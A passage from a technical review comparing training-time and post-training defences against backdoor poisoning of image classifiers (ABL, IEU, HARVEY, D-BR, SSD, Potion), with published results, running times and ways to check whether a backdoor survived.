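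HARVEY's results are the most consistent, with an ASR below 2% in every test in the table and at most 2.15% on three further networks. Because HARVEY deletes the samples it suspects, these results depend on its very high recall. Under WaNet on ResNet-18, it missed 73 of the 5,000 poisoned images. Those 73 images made up 0.17% of the data for the final training, and the new model had an ASR of 1.22%.

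Zhao and Wressnegger also tried to disrupt HARVEY by replacing part of the dataset with copies of a single clean image. A network learns these copies as easily as the poisoned samples, so the reference model might flag them instead of the poisoned samples. HARVEY still kept the ASR at or below 2.57%, but clean accuracy fell as low as 88.12%.

### Why results for ABL differ so much

On CIFAR-10, ABL's average ASR ranges from 5.54% to 58.2%, depending on who tested it and how.

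| Tester | Network | Attacks | ASR | CA | How the tester set up ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | WideResNet-16-1 | 10 | 7.69% | 84.76% | γ of 0.5, unlearning for 20 epochs |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | WideResNet-16-1 | 6 | 5.54% | 82.82% | Best of six γ values, unlearning for 5 epochs |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | ResNet-18 | 6 | 11.23% | 88.49% | The same |
| Li | Vision transformer | 11 | 58.2% | 91.45% | Unlearn set of poisoned images only, rate tuned on one attack |

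The first two figures are closer than they look. Li and colleagues included the Composite attack, whose trigger mixes ordinary image features and which still succeeded 29.81% of the time after ABL. Without it, their average success rate is 5.23%. On the five attacks that both groups tested with this network, the average after ABL was 5.82% for Zhao and Wressnegger and 8.31% for Li and colleagues. The difference may be because Zhao and Wressnegger chose the best γ after seeing the results, or because the triggers differed. For example, their Blend trigger was a Hello Kitty picture, while Li and colleagues used random pixels.

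Most of the rise to 11.23% on ResNet-18 comes from WaNet, which still succeeded 55.81% of the time. The other five listed attacks succeeded 3.07% of the time on average. The six results listed in the published table average 11.86% rather than 11.23%, and the printed averages for several defences make sense only if they include a seventh attack whose row is missing.

Li's 58.2% is an average over two distinct groups of attacks. The six that survived ABL still succeeded 97.9% of the time on average, compared with 10.5% for the other five. Selecting the wrong samples can't explain the difference, but the unlearning rate might, since Li had tuned it on only one version of BadNets. For IEU, by contrast, Li fixed the settings for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet before running any experiments.

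### Running times

ABL adds little time to an ordinary training run. Li and colleagues measured about 230 seconds for isolating the suspect samples on CIFAR-10, less than 10% of a 40-minute run. On their ImageNet subset, it took about 140 seconds, less than 3% of an 80-minute run.

Zhao and Wressnegger timed ABL and HARVEY on the same hardware:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | ABL | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|
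| CIFAR-10 | 0.52 hours | 0.56 hours | 0.95 hours |
| GTSRB | 0.42 hours | 0.55 hours | 0.74 hours |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.19 hours | 3.48 hours | 5.68 hours |

HARVEY is slower than ABL on all three datasets in the paper's own measurements, although the text describes it as slightly faster. On CIFAR-10, HARVEY's first selection takes about 6 minutes, the 20 rounds about 26 minutes and the final training about 25 minutes. The second split takes about 20 seconds. The rounds are quick because the reference model mostly trains on a small part of the data.

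The times for ABL are for a single run with settings already chosen. Trying all six values of γ on CIFAR-10 would take about 3.4 hours, more than three times as long as HARVEY takes.

Li does not give running times for IEU. Beyond ordinary fine-tuning, IEU trains a one-layer model, scores each image with it, and makes the unlearning updates, so it should take moderately more compute. IEU and ABL each needed at most 20 GB of graphics memory, compared with 39 GB for I-BAU.

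### Splitting the data or suppressing the backdoor

Several other defences divide the data or suppress the backdoor during training. The results in this table are from Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on CIFAR-10, averaged over their attacks.

| Defence | How it works | ASR / CA, WideResNet-16-1 | ASR / CA, ResNet-18 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBD | Learns from images without labels, then keeps the labels of half the data | 39.28% / 69.26% | 73.04% / 91.46% | 19.25 |
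| D-ST | Separates samples by how much they react to changes in the image | 82.87% / 87.31% | 25.46% / 91.62% | 1.76 |
| CBD | Trains one model to learn the backdoor and a second to be independent of it | 15.04% / 85.89% | 16.41% / 90.09% | 0.60 |
| ASD | Keeps updating a clean group and removes the labels of all other samples | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

DBD and ASD both use semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled and unlabelled images together. If the false label "aeroplane" is removed from a picture of a frog with a patch, the model can still learn from the picture, but no label links the patch to aeroplanes. This wastes less data than deleting the picture. It also avoids a problem that *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* describes in ABL, where unlearning suspected samples directly can also remove useful image features.

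HARVEY could also use the suspects this way. When Zhao and Wressnegger replaced its final training with semi-supervised learning, the ASR fell under all four attacks tested, for example from 1.22% to 0.48% under WaNet. Clean accuracy rose under Blend but fell slightly under the other three, and the final training took six times as long. Because the ASR was already near 1%, they did not consider the extra time worthwhile.

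The weak results for DBD and D-ST show how much these defences depend on separating poisoned samples from clean ones. On ResNet-18, DBD removed the labels of only 60% of the poisoned images on average, so the labelled half was still almost 8% poisoned. D-ST found 85% of the poisoned samples with ResNet-18 but only 39% with the smaller WideResNet-16-1. Zhao and Wressnegger say this is because the small network can't learn the real task well enough to recognise clean samples. Looking for poisoned samples is easier, because even a small network can learn a backdoor.

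ASD, the method of *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, tries to correct early mistakes by dividing the data again at every epoch. ABL selects its unlearn set once, and any poisoned image it misses stays in the retained data for the rest of the run. ASD's run on CIFAR-10 has three stages:

1. For the first 60 epochs, the clean group starts with ten known clean images per class and grows by ten per class every five epochs. The additions are the samples with the lowest loss in each class.
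2. From epoch 60 to 90, the clean group takes in the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss.
3. From epoch 90 to 120, it also takes in clean images that are hard to learn, which ASD recognises by how slowly their loss falls in a temporary copy of the model.

In ASD, the model learns labels only from the clean group, so a low loss indicates a clean sample, whereas in ABL it indicates a poisoned one. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test ASD because they compared only defences that need no clean data.

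### Newer training pipelines

Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), who also developed HARVEY, reverse its selection in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*. They select a coreset, a small but informative part of the dataset, and train the final model on it. They score each sample by adding up the model's uncertainty about it during training. Poisoned samples are rare and easy to predict, so preferring uncertain samples tends to leave the poisoned ones out. In each epoch, the model unlearns the samples already in the coreset, which are mostly clean, to widen the gap between clean and poisoned samples. They report consistent protection with a negligible loss of accuracy.

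As in HARVEY, unlearning here helps select the data, and the final model learns only from data judged clean. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* describes another recent method, MCCI (2025), as using a causal model to separate the trigger from the features that really define a class.

Some work on time series, such as sensor readings, keeps ABL's original order of steps. E2ABL (2024) extends ABL to time-series classification. *TrojanTime* unlearns the isolated 5% of samples without retraining the model from scratch, and gives the unlearning term an adjustable weight, which can speed up forgetting early on. *TimeGuard* (2026) proposes a separate training-time defence for forecasting and argues that E2ABL doesn't explicitly account for the order of events in time.

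The comparisons by Zhao and Wressnegger and by Li each come from a paper that proposes a new defence, and in both papers the new defence performed best in most tests. A benchmark run by researchers with no defence of their own, using the same attacks, networks and tuning rules for every defence, would be stronger evidence.

### Choosing an arrangement

These results give a defender who controls the whole run and can accept nearly twice the training time good reason to discard the suspected samples, as HARVEY does. The final model never undergoes gradient ascent, so the defender doesn't have to guess an unlearning rate, and even many false alarms only remove some training data. The difficulty is achieving high recall, because the poisoned samples the defender misses can bring the backdoor back.

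Late unlearning suits a defender who can confidently identify some but not most of the poisoned samples, or for whom a second full training run is too expensive. The defender can also save the model before the last stage and repeat only the unlearning at a different rate, if they have a way to tell whether the backdoor is gone.

Interleaving is attractive for fine-tuning a pretrained model because the main model unlearns suspect images from the start, before the backdoor is established. It also tolerates some clean images in the unlearn set. But it needs more of the poison than ABL does, and a scoring model that has difficulty learning the clean data. The GTSRB results suggest that a defender should check the distribution of scores before starting, and choose another arrangement if the scoring model predicts a large share of the images in every class with high probability.

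## Checking the result and recognising failure

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so they have to rely on indirect signs that the unlearn set was right and the backdoor is gone.

### Checks before unlearning

A histogram of the scores shows whether the scoring model has separated a group of samples from the rest. Li plotted the scores for the ISSBA attack on three datasets. The scores overlapped most on GTSRB, where IEU failed completely, so a histogram without a gap is a good reason to stop.

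A model can still have a backdoor when no group of training samples has a suspiciously low loss. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, confirms that the loss usually falls much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, especially when the poisoning is strong. But in some BadNets runs the loss on poisoned training samples was no lower than on clean ones, although the trigger worked very well on test images.

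The number of suspects in each class is a second sign, and it also helps to set the cut-off. If the classes differ in size, the defender should compare the percentage selected from each class instead of the count. At the same false positive rate, a class with 2,000 images produces ten times as many false alarms as one with 200.

Looking at the selected images takes little effort and is often informative. Li and colleagues show samples that ABL isolated under BadNets, with and without local gradient ascent (LGA). With LGA, a person would see the patch in every selected CIFAR-10 image. Without LGA, precision was 26%, so a random sample of 20 images would contain about five with the patch. Even at 14% precision, the chance that a sample of 20 contains no poisoned images is about 5%.

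A person can't see the triggers of WaNet or ISSBA, but these attacks change labels, so a person can notice that a slightly warped image of a frog is labelled "aeroplane". In a clean-label attack with a faint trigger, both the image and the label look right, so inspecting the samples helps little.

### Checks after unlearning

Measuring clean accuracy requires a set of images that the defender trusts. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) review 183 papers on backdoor defences and describe such a set as a standard assumption in the field. ABL, IEU and HARVEY can all run without one, but a defender still needs one to find out whether the method has damaged the model. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 90%, the margin of error is almost two percentage points either way, while 10,000 images reduce it to about 0.6 points.

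Clean accuracy shows whether the model still works, but not whether the backdoor is gone. Four of Li's results make this clear:

| Dataset, attack and defence | CA without a defence | CA after the defence | ASR after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Trojan (square trigger), ABL | 98.31% | 98.27% | 99.62% |
| GTSRB, ISSBA, IEU | 95.91% | 93.52% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ISSBA, ABL | 98.13% | 37.62% | 100% |
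| CIFAR-10, BadNets (white patch), IEU | 98.36% | 98.19% | 0.96% |

The first and last models have almost the same clean accuracy, but the backdoor works in only one of them. The third model lost most of its accuracy and still kept the backdoor. On GTSRB, IEU completely failed to stop only one of the eleven attacks, ISSBA, and its clean accuracy was higher under that attack than under any other.

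The defender can use some of the suspect training samples as a rough substitute for triggered test images. In the final stage, the defender neither trains on nor unlearns a random subset of the suspect samples, say a fifth. If the model still predicts the given label for nearly all of this subset afterwards, the backdoor has probably survived.

This check is more reliable when precision is high. In the CIFAR-10 example, a tenth of the poisoned images really are aeroplanes, and a good model should still classify them as aeroplanes. Suppose the model classifies 98% of the clean suspects correctly. With a precision of 95%, it would assign about 14% of the reserved suspects to their given label if the backdoor were gone, and almost 100% if it were intact. With a precision of 14%, the two figures would be 86% and 98%, which are much harder to tell apart.

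This check is a suggestion that the research on ABL, IEU and HARVEY has not validated. It doesn't work for clean-label attacks, where the given label is correct. In ABL, the model has trained on the reserved images in earlier epochs, so it may remember some of them individually.

### Recovering a candidate trigger

A defender who can reconstruct the trigger can estimate the ASR directly. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method, searches for a small change to correctly labelled images that makes the model assign them to a given class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, it is probably the target class. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) notes that Neural Cleanse requires the model and a small set of correctly labelled samples. A related method, TABOR, tries to rule out false triggers by assuming that the real one is a geometric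 shape or symbol in a corner of the image.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that recovered triggers resemble the real ones. They used Neural Cleanse and 500 clean images to reconstruct trigger patterns from backdoored CIFAR-10 models, then unlearned those patterns. When they tested with the real trigger, the ASR had fallen from 100% to 0.12% for BadNets, 5.33% for Trojan, 1.17% for Blend and 3.21% for SIG. The Trojan result may contain a copying error, because its ASR and clean accuracy (79.78%) match ABL's result against another attack, DFST, in the main experiments.

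A defender who has suspects can also start from them:

1. Compare the suspects pixel by pixel and look for an area that hardly varies among them but does vary in other images.
2. Copy that area onto trusted images from other classes.
3. Run these images through the model saved before unlearning, and count how many it assigns to the suspected target class.
4. If the count is high, repeat the test with the model after unlearning.

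The third step is essential because, if the candidate trigger never activated the backdoor, a low count after unlearning doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. The procedure suits a fixed patch, but it can't recover the triggers of Dynamic or ISSBA, which differ from image to image, or the warping in WaNet, which moves pixels without adding a pattern to copy.

### When poisoned and clean scores overlap

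Li tested WaNet on CIFAR-10 as an example of a weak attack, one with a lower attack success rate (ASR) when there is no defence. The scoring model did not separate WaNet's poisoned images well from the clean ones.

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.81% | 97.39% |
| I-BAU (uses clean images) | 10.26% | 90.24% |
| IEU | 26.01% | 94.17% |
| ABL | 0% | 10.00% |

ABL's attack success rate of zero is worthless because the model's accuracy is at chance level, which a defender would notice at once. Under BadNets, the same unlearning rate preserved an accuracy of 98.11%. IEU's failure is easier to miss because accuracy is only three points lower than without a defence, but the trigger still works on about a quarter of the images.

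Li concludes that the weaker the attack, the worse the defence performs. SIG on Tiny ImageNet fits this pattern. Its ASR was 67.99% without a defence and 7.77% after IEU, IEU's worst result on that dataset. But unlearning can also fail against a strong attack. Zhao and Wressnegger tested ABL against WaNet on GTSRB, where the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time without a defence. ABL reduced the ASR to 5.56% on the small WideResNet-16-1 but left it at 99.92% on ResNet-18. A defender who changes the network therefore can't assume that earlier settings still work.

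On an easy dataset, clean samples also score highly, so their scores overlap with those of the poisoned samples. Li gives this as the reason IEU's ASR was 100% against ISSBA on GTSRB. In the same tests, ABL reduced the ASR to 3.63% using an unlearn set that contained only poisoned images, so unlearning can remove this backdoor once the defender has found the right images. Li recommends replacing the small scoring model with a better selection method. HARVEY's reference model might be one, since it kept the ASR below 1% in all twelve of Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on GTSRB, though they didn't include ISSBA.

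Starting from a pretrained model can also change which samples the model learns first. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested ABL on classifiers built on pretrained encoders, networks that turn images into general-purpose features. In one of its threat settings, ABL isolated clean samples instead of poisoned ones when it selected 1% or 5% of the data. The model learned BadNets samples at about the same speed as clean ones, and learned clean samples faster than those poisoned with Blend. In another setting, the model learned the poisoned samples faster only in the first few epochs. A network trained end to end in the same study did learn the poisoned samples faster, which is the difference ABL relies on.

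Deleting the suspected samples instead of unlearning them still depends on good selection. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024) describes perfect separation as infeasible, and found that fewer than five poisoned samples in the supposedly clean data noticeably raised the attack success rate. HARVEY tolerated 73 missed images under WaNet, so the number a defender can safely miss evidently varies with the attack and the training method.

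### Triggers that resemble natural content

Li and colleagues suggest that Blend and SIG are difficult for ABL because their triggers mix with the background and resemble patterns that also occur in clean images. Their own results support this for Blend but hardly for SIG:

| Dataset | ASR after ABL, BadNets | ASR after ABL, Blend | ASR after ABL, SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.04% | 16.23% | 0.09% |
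| GTSRB | 0.03% | 24.59% | 5.13% |
| ImageNet subset | 0.94% | 21.42% | 0.18% |

ABL failed more badly in later tests. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the Blend attack still succeeded 97.70% of the time after ABL on GTSRB with ResNet-18, and 99.99% of the time on Tiny ImageNet. In Li's tests, the SIG attack still succeeded 97.94% of the time after ABL on CIFAR-10 and 95.53% on GTSRB. As with ABL's other failures in those tests, the cause is more likely the unlearning rate than wrongly selected images.

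Li's version of SIG poisons every training image in the target class, so the model never sees a clean example of that class. Without a defence, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.75%, about ten points lower than under the other attacks. A model that recognised no clean images from one of the ten classes would lose roughly that much. IEU reduced the attack success rate to zero, but accuracy was still only 87.67%, because breaking the link between trigger and label doesn't teach the model a class for which it has no clean examples. A defender who measures accuracy for each class would notice the gap and could collect new images for that class.

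### Unstable or excessive ascent

When Li defended VGG-11 against Smooth with IEU, the losses became undefined and clean accuracy was 73.78%, compared with 88.86% to 90.22% under the other three attacks on the same network. The ASR was 9.70%, so the defence largely worked against the backdoor but damaged the model.

Too much gradient ascent can also ruin a model without producing an undefined loss. Li saw accuracy collapse on CIFAR-10 at high unlearning rates for ABL, and the same happened on the other datasets. Accuracy fell to 3.56% and then 0.95% on GTSRB, and to 0.50% on Tiny ImageNet. A defender without labelled test data can still detect this by counting how often the model predicts each class. Repeating the count every few hundred updates limits the damage.

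### When there is no poison

Most defenders will probably use these methods on data that no one has attacked, so the cost on clean data matters. Abad and colleagues list insufficient reporting of how defences behave without an attack among the gaps in the field. Both Li and colleagues and Zhao and Wressnegger did measure it:

| Defence | Dataset and network | CA, ordinary training | CA, defended | Difference in points |
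|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 89.12% | 88.41% | −0.71 |
| ABL | GTSRB, WideResNet-16-1 | 97.87% | 96.41% | −1.46 |
| ABL | ImageNet subset, ResNet-34 | 89.93% | 88.31% | −1.62 |
| HARVEY | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 89.42% | 88.52% | −0.90 |
| HARVEY | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.87% | 93.79% | −0.08 |
| HARVEY | GTSRB, WideResNet-16-1 | 97.42% | 96.12% | −1.30 |
| HARVEY | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.10% | 97.38% | −0.72 |
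| HARVEY | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 58.35% | 57.78% | −0.57 |

On the small network, ABL and HARVEY reduce accuracy by about the same amount. For IEU, Li reports accuracies between 91.22% and 98.21% on clean CIFAR-10 data across seven networks, but gives no figures for undefended models trained on the same clean data. The nearest comparison is with undefended models trained on BadNets data, and IEU's accuracies range from 0.25 points lower to 0.72 points higher. All these figures are for the stricter cut-off of 0.99.

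Averages like these can hide serious damage to a small class. One of the collapsed GTSRB models scored 0.95%, or 120 of the 12,630 test images, which implies that one type of sign makes up less than 1% of the test set. If a model could no longer recognise that sign at all, its overall accuracy would fall by less than ABL's average loss on clean GTSRB data.

ABL selects the samples with the lowest loss, so the clean samples most at risk are the easy ones, such as near-identical photographs or images from a class with a very simple appearance. Rare and difficult samples are relatively safe because their loss is high. Li and colleagues suggest that ABL might help on clean data by preventing the model from overfitting to easy samples, but their accuracy figures show no benefit.

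Unusual clean images are less safe from IEU, which also selects clean images that the scoring model confidently misclassifies. If the scoring model mistakes an unusual lorry for a car, IEU unlearns the correct label, "lorry". Because gradient ascent has the strongest effect on labels with a low probability, unlearning the model's few examples of unusual lorries could do the most damage.

### Attackers who know the defence

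An attacker who knows how these defences select samples may try to make poison that the model does not learn early. Li and colleagues considered this but left it to future work, because they did not see how an attacker could keep the loss high without controlling the training. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* reports that attacks optimised for stealth can bypass a group of defences that rely on the poisoned training data. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* lists ABL, ASD and PIPD as methods that depend on early learning, so an attack that prevents the poison from being learned early could threaten all three.

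HARVEY kept the attack success rate low when Zhao and Wressnegger tried to make it flag clean images instead of poisoned ones. The worst of the twelve results was for WaNet, where 0.51% of the final training data was still poisoned, three times as much as in the ordinary WaNet test. Clean accuracy was 1.0 to 5.4 points lower than in the ordinary tests, partly because the attack itself leaves fewer useful training images. These results are encouraging, but the tests used the usual kind of poisoned samples, so they don't show how well HARVEY would work against poison that the model learns slowly.

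Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know how the defence works, and rarely consider clean-label attacks. Over 73% of the defences they reviewed were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% were tested on the much larger ImageNet-1K. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with attacks including WaNet and Narcissus. The defences they selected did substantially worse on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks than published results suggested.

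### Diagnosing a failure

The remedies in this table combine the published suggestions with inferences from the results above.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The histogram has no gap, and the suspects come from many classes | The data contain little or no poison, or the scoring model learns clean and poisoned samples equally fast | Do not unlearn. Try a stricter cut-off or a different scoring model |
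| One class dominates, but its suspects look normal and have correct labels | The class is easy or repetitive, or the attack is clean-label | Repeat the scoring with another random start, and look for a faint pattern that the suspects share |
| The model still assigns nearly all the reserved suspects to their given label | The backdoor survived, precision is low, or the attack is clean-label | Estimate precision first. If it is high, raise the unlearning rate in small steps |
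| A candidate trigger works both before and after unlearning | Unlearning was too weak, or the defender missed too much of the poison | Unlearn for longer, or improve the selection and train again |
| Accuracy collapses, and the model predicts mostly one class | The unlearning rate is too high | Return to the saved model and lower the rate |
| The loss jumps or becomes undefined | The unlearning rate reacts to single batches | Use a constant multiplier or a moving average of the loss |
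| Accuracy falls in only one class | The unlearn set contains clean images from that class, or the attacker poisoned most of the class | Return the clean images to the training data, or collect new ones |
| Accuracy falls slightly, and no check suggests a backdoor | The defence unlearned or deleted clean samples from unpoisoned data | Compare with an ordinary model, and run every check on that model before using it |

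## Applying the method to a model that is already trained

Many defenders suspect a backdoor only once the model is in use. By then, the model's prediction probabilities don't reliably indicate which training samples are poisoned, and a defender who downloaded the model has no training samples to check.

### Scores from the finished model

A defender with both the model and its training data could run every training image through the model and select those it predicts with the highest probability. But a well-trained network usually predicts almost all its training images with high probability, so a cut-off of 0.95 would select most of the dataset.

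A simplified calculation shows why the early gap closes. When the given label's probability p is close to 1, the loss is about 1 − p. Each update raises the label's logit by an amount proportional to 1 − p, which in turn reduces the loss by a fraction proportional to 1 − p. The loss ℓ therefore falls at a rate proportional to its own square:

dℓ/dt = −cℓ², which gives ℓ ≈ 1/(ct),

where t is the time since the network learned the image and c depends on the learning rate. Suppose the network learns a poisoned image at epoch 2 and a clean one at epoch 20.

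| Epoch | Loss on the clean image divided by loss on the poisoned image |
|---|---|
| 25 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 |

The calculation treats each image separately and keeps the learning rate constant, so it is only a rough guide. The poisoned image still has the lower loss at epoch 200, but ordinary differences between images can easily hide a 10% gap.

Label smoothing during training makes this worse, because it removes most of the differences between well-learned samples.

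Scoring the data with the trained model takes little compute, so it is still worth trying in case one class clearly stands out. If samples from every class score high, the defender needs another source of scores.

### Saved checkpoints and fresh scoring models

A training program may have saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model from earlier epochs. The defender can score the data with one of these and then unlearn the selected samples from the finished model. A log of early losses also works if it records the loss on each sample, because an average over each batch or epoch doesn't show which samples the model learned first.

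An early checkpoint is better than a late one, but ordinary training doesn't always produce a clear gap between poisoned and clean samples, as Li and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 without local gradient ascent (LGA). Developers also often crop and flip images throughout training, which can weaken the backdoor's effect and make poisoned samples harder to separate.

A defender with no useful checkpoint can train a new scoring model on the same data, using LGA and unaltered images. This takes 20 epochs on ABL's schedule, a fifth of a full run. The scoring model doesn't need the same architecture as the finished model, because the defender uses it only to find the poisoned samples.

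Unlearning makes more sense if the finished model took much longer to train than the scoring model. With HARVEY on CIFAR-10, however, sorting the data takes longer than training the final model, so a defender who has already sorted it may as well train a new model.

### Sensitivity to transformations

*Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples* (Chen, Wu and Wang, 2022) selects samples by how much the network's internal representation of an image changes when the image is rotated or shifted. A backdoored network represents a patched frog and a patched ship similarly, because the patch dominates both representations. Rotating the patched frog disrupts the patch, so its representation becomes more like those of other frogs. The representation of a clean frog changes much less when the image is rotated.

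In symbols, the score is

Δ(x) = ‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖²,

where f(x) is the list of numbers with which the network represents image x just before classifying it, and τ(x) is the rotated and shifted image. A high score suggests poison.

Chen and colleagues use this score in two defences. One is D-ST, which trains a new model. The other, D-BR, repairs a model that has already learned the backdoor:

1. Train a scoring model on the whole dataset for two epochs. By then, the trigger already works on more than 90% of the poisoned training images.
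2. Train the scoring model for a few more epochs to push the representations of different classes apart. Without this step, the score doesn't separate clean-label poison, because a poisoned aeroplane moves only a short distance to join the other aeroplanes.
3. Score all the images. Put the top 5% in the unlearn set, treat the bottom 20% as clean, and leave out the remaining 75%.
4. Take a separate model that has trained on the poisoned data for 200 epochs. Unlearn the unlearn set for one epoch by gradient ascent, then train on the clean group for one epoch. Repeat for 20 rounds.

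The scores therefore come from a briefly trained model, but the repaired model is fully trained. The experiments don't show that a finished model's own representations would work as well. A network that saw many rotated or shifted images during training might react less to these changes.

D-BR did far better than ABL in the paper's own tests with ResNet-18:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, seven attacks: ASR / CA | CIFAR-100, four attacks: ASR / CA |
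|---|---|---|
| None | 97.29% / 92.46% | 99.77% / 74.43% |
| ABL | 25.75% / 80.21% | 0.01% / 57.69% |
| D-BR | 0.31% / 92.42% | 0.07% / 73.36% |

Chen and colleagues also replaced their transformation score with other scores, keeping the rest of D-BR the same. One was ABL's score, the loss under LGA, which comes close to a direct test of high-probability selection on a fully trained model. ABL's score worked well against BadNets, SIG and CL, but the ASR under Blend was 24.72%. With the transformation score, the ASR was below 0.5% under all four attacks. Spectral signatures and DBD's loss score both failed under BadNets, Blend and CL.

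Training on clean images is essential. With gradient ascent alone, the ASR fell but clean accuracy kept declining, so the defender would have to stop at exactly the right epoch. Training on the clean group alone preserved accuracy but barely weakened the backdoor. Alternating between the two steps gave a low ASR and stable accuracy.

It also makes mistakes in the unlearn set less harmful. For SIG, Chen and colleagues poisoned 500 images, or 10% of the target class, but D-BR always selects 2,500 images to unlearn, so at least 80% of them were clean. D-BR still reduced the ASR from 99.69% to 0.24%, and clean accuracy fell only from 92.88% to 92.73%.

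D-BR doesn't need to find most of the poisoned images either. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 20% of the images that an attack could use, a dirty-label attack had about 9,000 of them. The unlearn set could contain at most 28% of these. After D-BR, the average ASR over four attacks was 2.36%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The missed images mostly stay in the 75% that D-BR leaves out, so the model doesn't keep relearning the backdoor from them.

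However, how well the transformation score works may depend on the network. Chen and colleagues report an average ASR of 1.21% for D-ST on CIFAR-10, but D-ST did much worse in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, especially on the smaller network. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test D-BR, so it is unclear whether it would have done better.

*Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training sample contributed to a particular prediction, to look for poisoned samples. The defender must start from a suspicious prediction but does not have to assume that the model learned the poison early.

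### When the defender has found only some of the poison

ABL and IEU both tolerate some missed poisoned samples, though to different degrees. Researchers who study models that are already trained call this problem corrective unlearning, where a developer has identified some of the harmful training samples and wants to undo the effect of all of them.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* and tested five methods. For their main CIFAR-10 backdoor test, they added a small white patch to 500 training images, 1% of the dataset, and gave them all the same label. They ran each method with different fractions of the poisoned images identified, from 10% to 100%.

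They measured how often the repaired model gave triggered test images their correct label. This is a stricter test than the ASR, because the attack can fail while the prediction is still wrong, as when the model classifies a patched frog as a cat.

| Method | How it works | Effect when the developer has identified only part of the poison | Average change in accuracy on clean images, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
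| Retraining | Trains a new model without the identified images | No improvement below 80% | +0.75 |
| Fine-tuning | Trains all layers further on the retained data | Poor | +0.97 |
| Bad Teacher | Makes predictions on the identified images random | Poor | +0.29 |
| SCRUB | Moves away from the old predictions on the identified images, then trains on the retained data | Poor | +0.69 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) | Shrinks the weights that matter most for the identified images | Works from 10% | −8.94 |

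The retraining result shows that a small amount of poison can preserve a backdoor. If a developer finds 80% of the 500 poisoned images and retrains without them, the remaining 100 make up only 0.2% of the training set, but the new model still learns the backdoor from them. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also notes that the task becomes harder as the identified share falls.

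SCRUB and D-BR both alternate between unlearning and ordinary training, but SCRUB trains on everything the developer hasn't identified as poisoned, while D-BR trains only on images it has identified as likely to be clean. This difference probably explains much of the gap in their results, although the two papers used different networks and poisoning rates. A defender who isn't sure about a sample should leave it out of both stages.

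SCRUB did much better on PCam, a set of medical images with only two classes. If the attacker's label is wrong, a model that stops predicting it can only predict the correct one. With ten classes, the model can switch to another wrong class.

SSD doesn't train the model at all, so it can't relearn the backdoor from missed images. For each weight, it compares the importance for the identified images, I_poison, with the average importance for the whole training set, I_all. If I_poison is more than α times I_all, the new weight is

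old weight × λ × I_all / I_poison,

but never larger than the old one. With α = 10 and λ = 1, for example, SSD leaves a weight alone if it is five times as important for the identified images, but divides it by 50 if it is 50 times as important.

Goel and colleagues suggest this works because a few weights connect the trigger to the label. In their backdoored model, the importance ratio for some weights was around 800. In models that had learned to confuse two classes because many labels were swapped, the ratio stayed below 200, and SSD gave no improvement.

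The large loss of accuracy makes plain SSD hard to use. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, make two changes to reduce it. One concerns how SSD estimates a weight's importance. An earlier version of SSD measures how much a small change to the weight affects the squared size of the model's output, ‖f(x)‖². By the chain rule,

∂‖f(x)‖²/∂w = 2‖f(x)‖ × ∂‖f(x)‖/∂w,

so images with large outputs count more. Schoepf and colleagues use ‖f(x)‖ without the square, which they found gives fewer extreme ratios and damages fewer useful weights.

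The other change is a way to choose how strongly to dampen the weights. The search tests different strengths and measures how far accuracy on the identified poison falls. It then adds a margin, because the unidentified poison may need slightly stronger dampening. The developer doesn't have to know how much poison remains.

Schoepf and colleagues tested poisoning rates of 0.2%, 1% and 2% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with anything from a single poisoned image to all of them identified. These are the averages:

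| Method | Share of the poison's effect corrected | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 40.68% | Not given with the averages |
| SSD | 83.41% | 5.68% |
| Potion | 93.72% | 1.41% |

These results are encouraging for partial selection, but they come from better selections than prediction probabilities usually provide. In both papers, every identified image is poisoned. Goel and colleagues also assume that the identified images are a random sample of the poisoned ones, as they would be if a developer carefully inspected a random part of the dataset. Selecting high-probability images tends to pick the poisoned images that are easiest for the model, and it often includes clean images. If many of those clean images show aeroplanes, SSD could shrink weights that the model needs to recognise aeroplanes.

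Finding every poisoned sample doesn't guarantee that unlearning will remove the backdoor, either. *MUBox* (2025) gave unlearning methods all 5,000 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 test and found that the results varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings.

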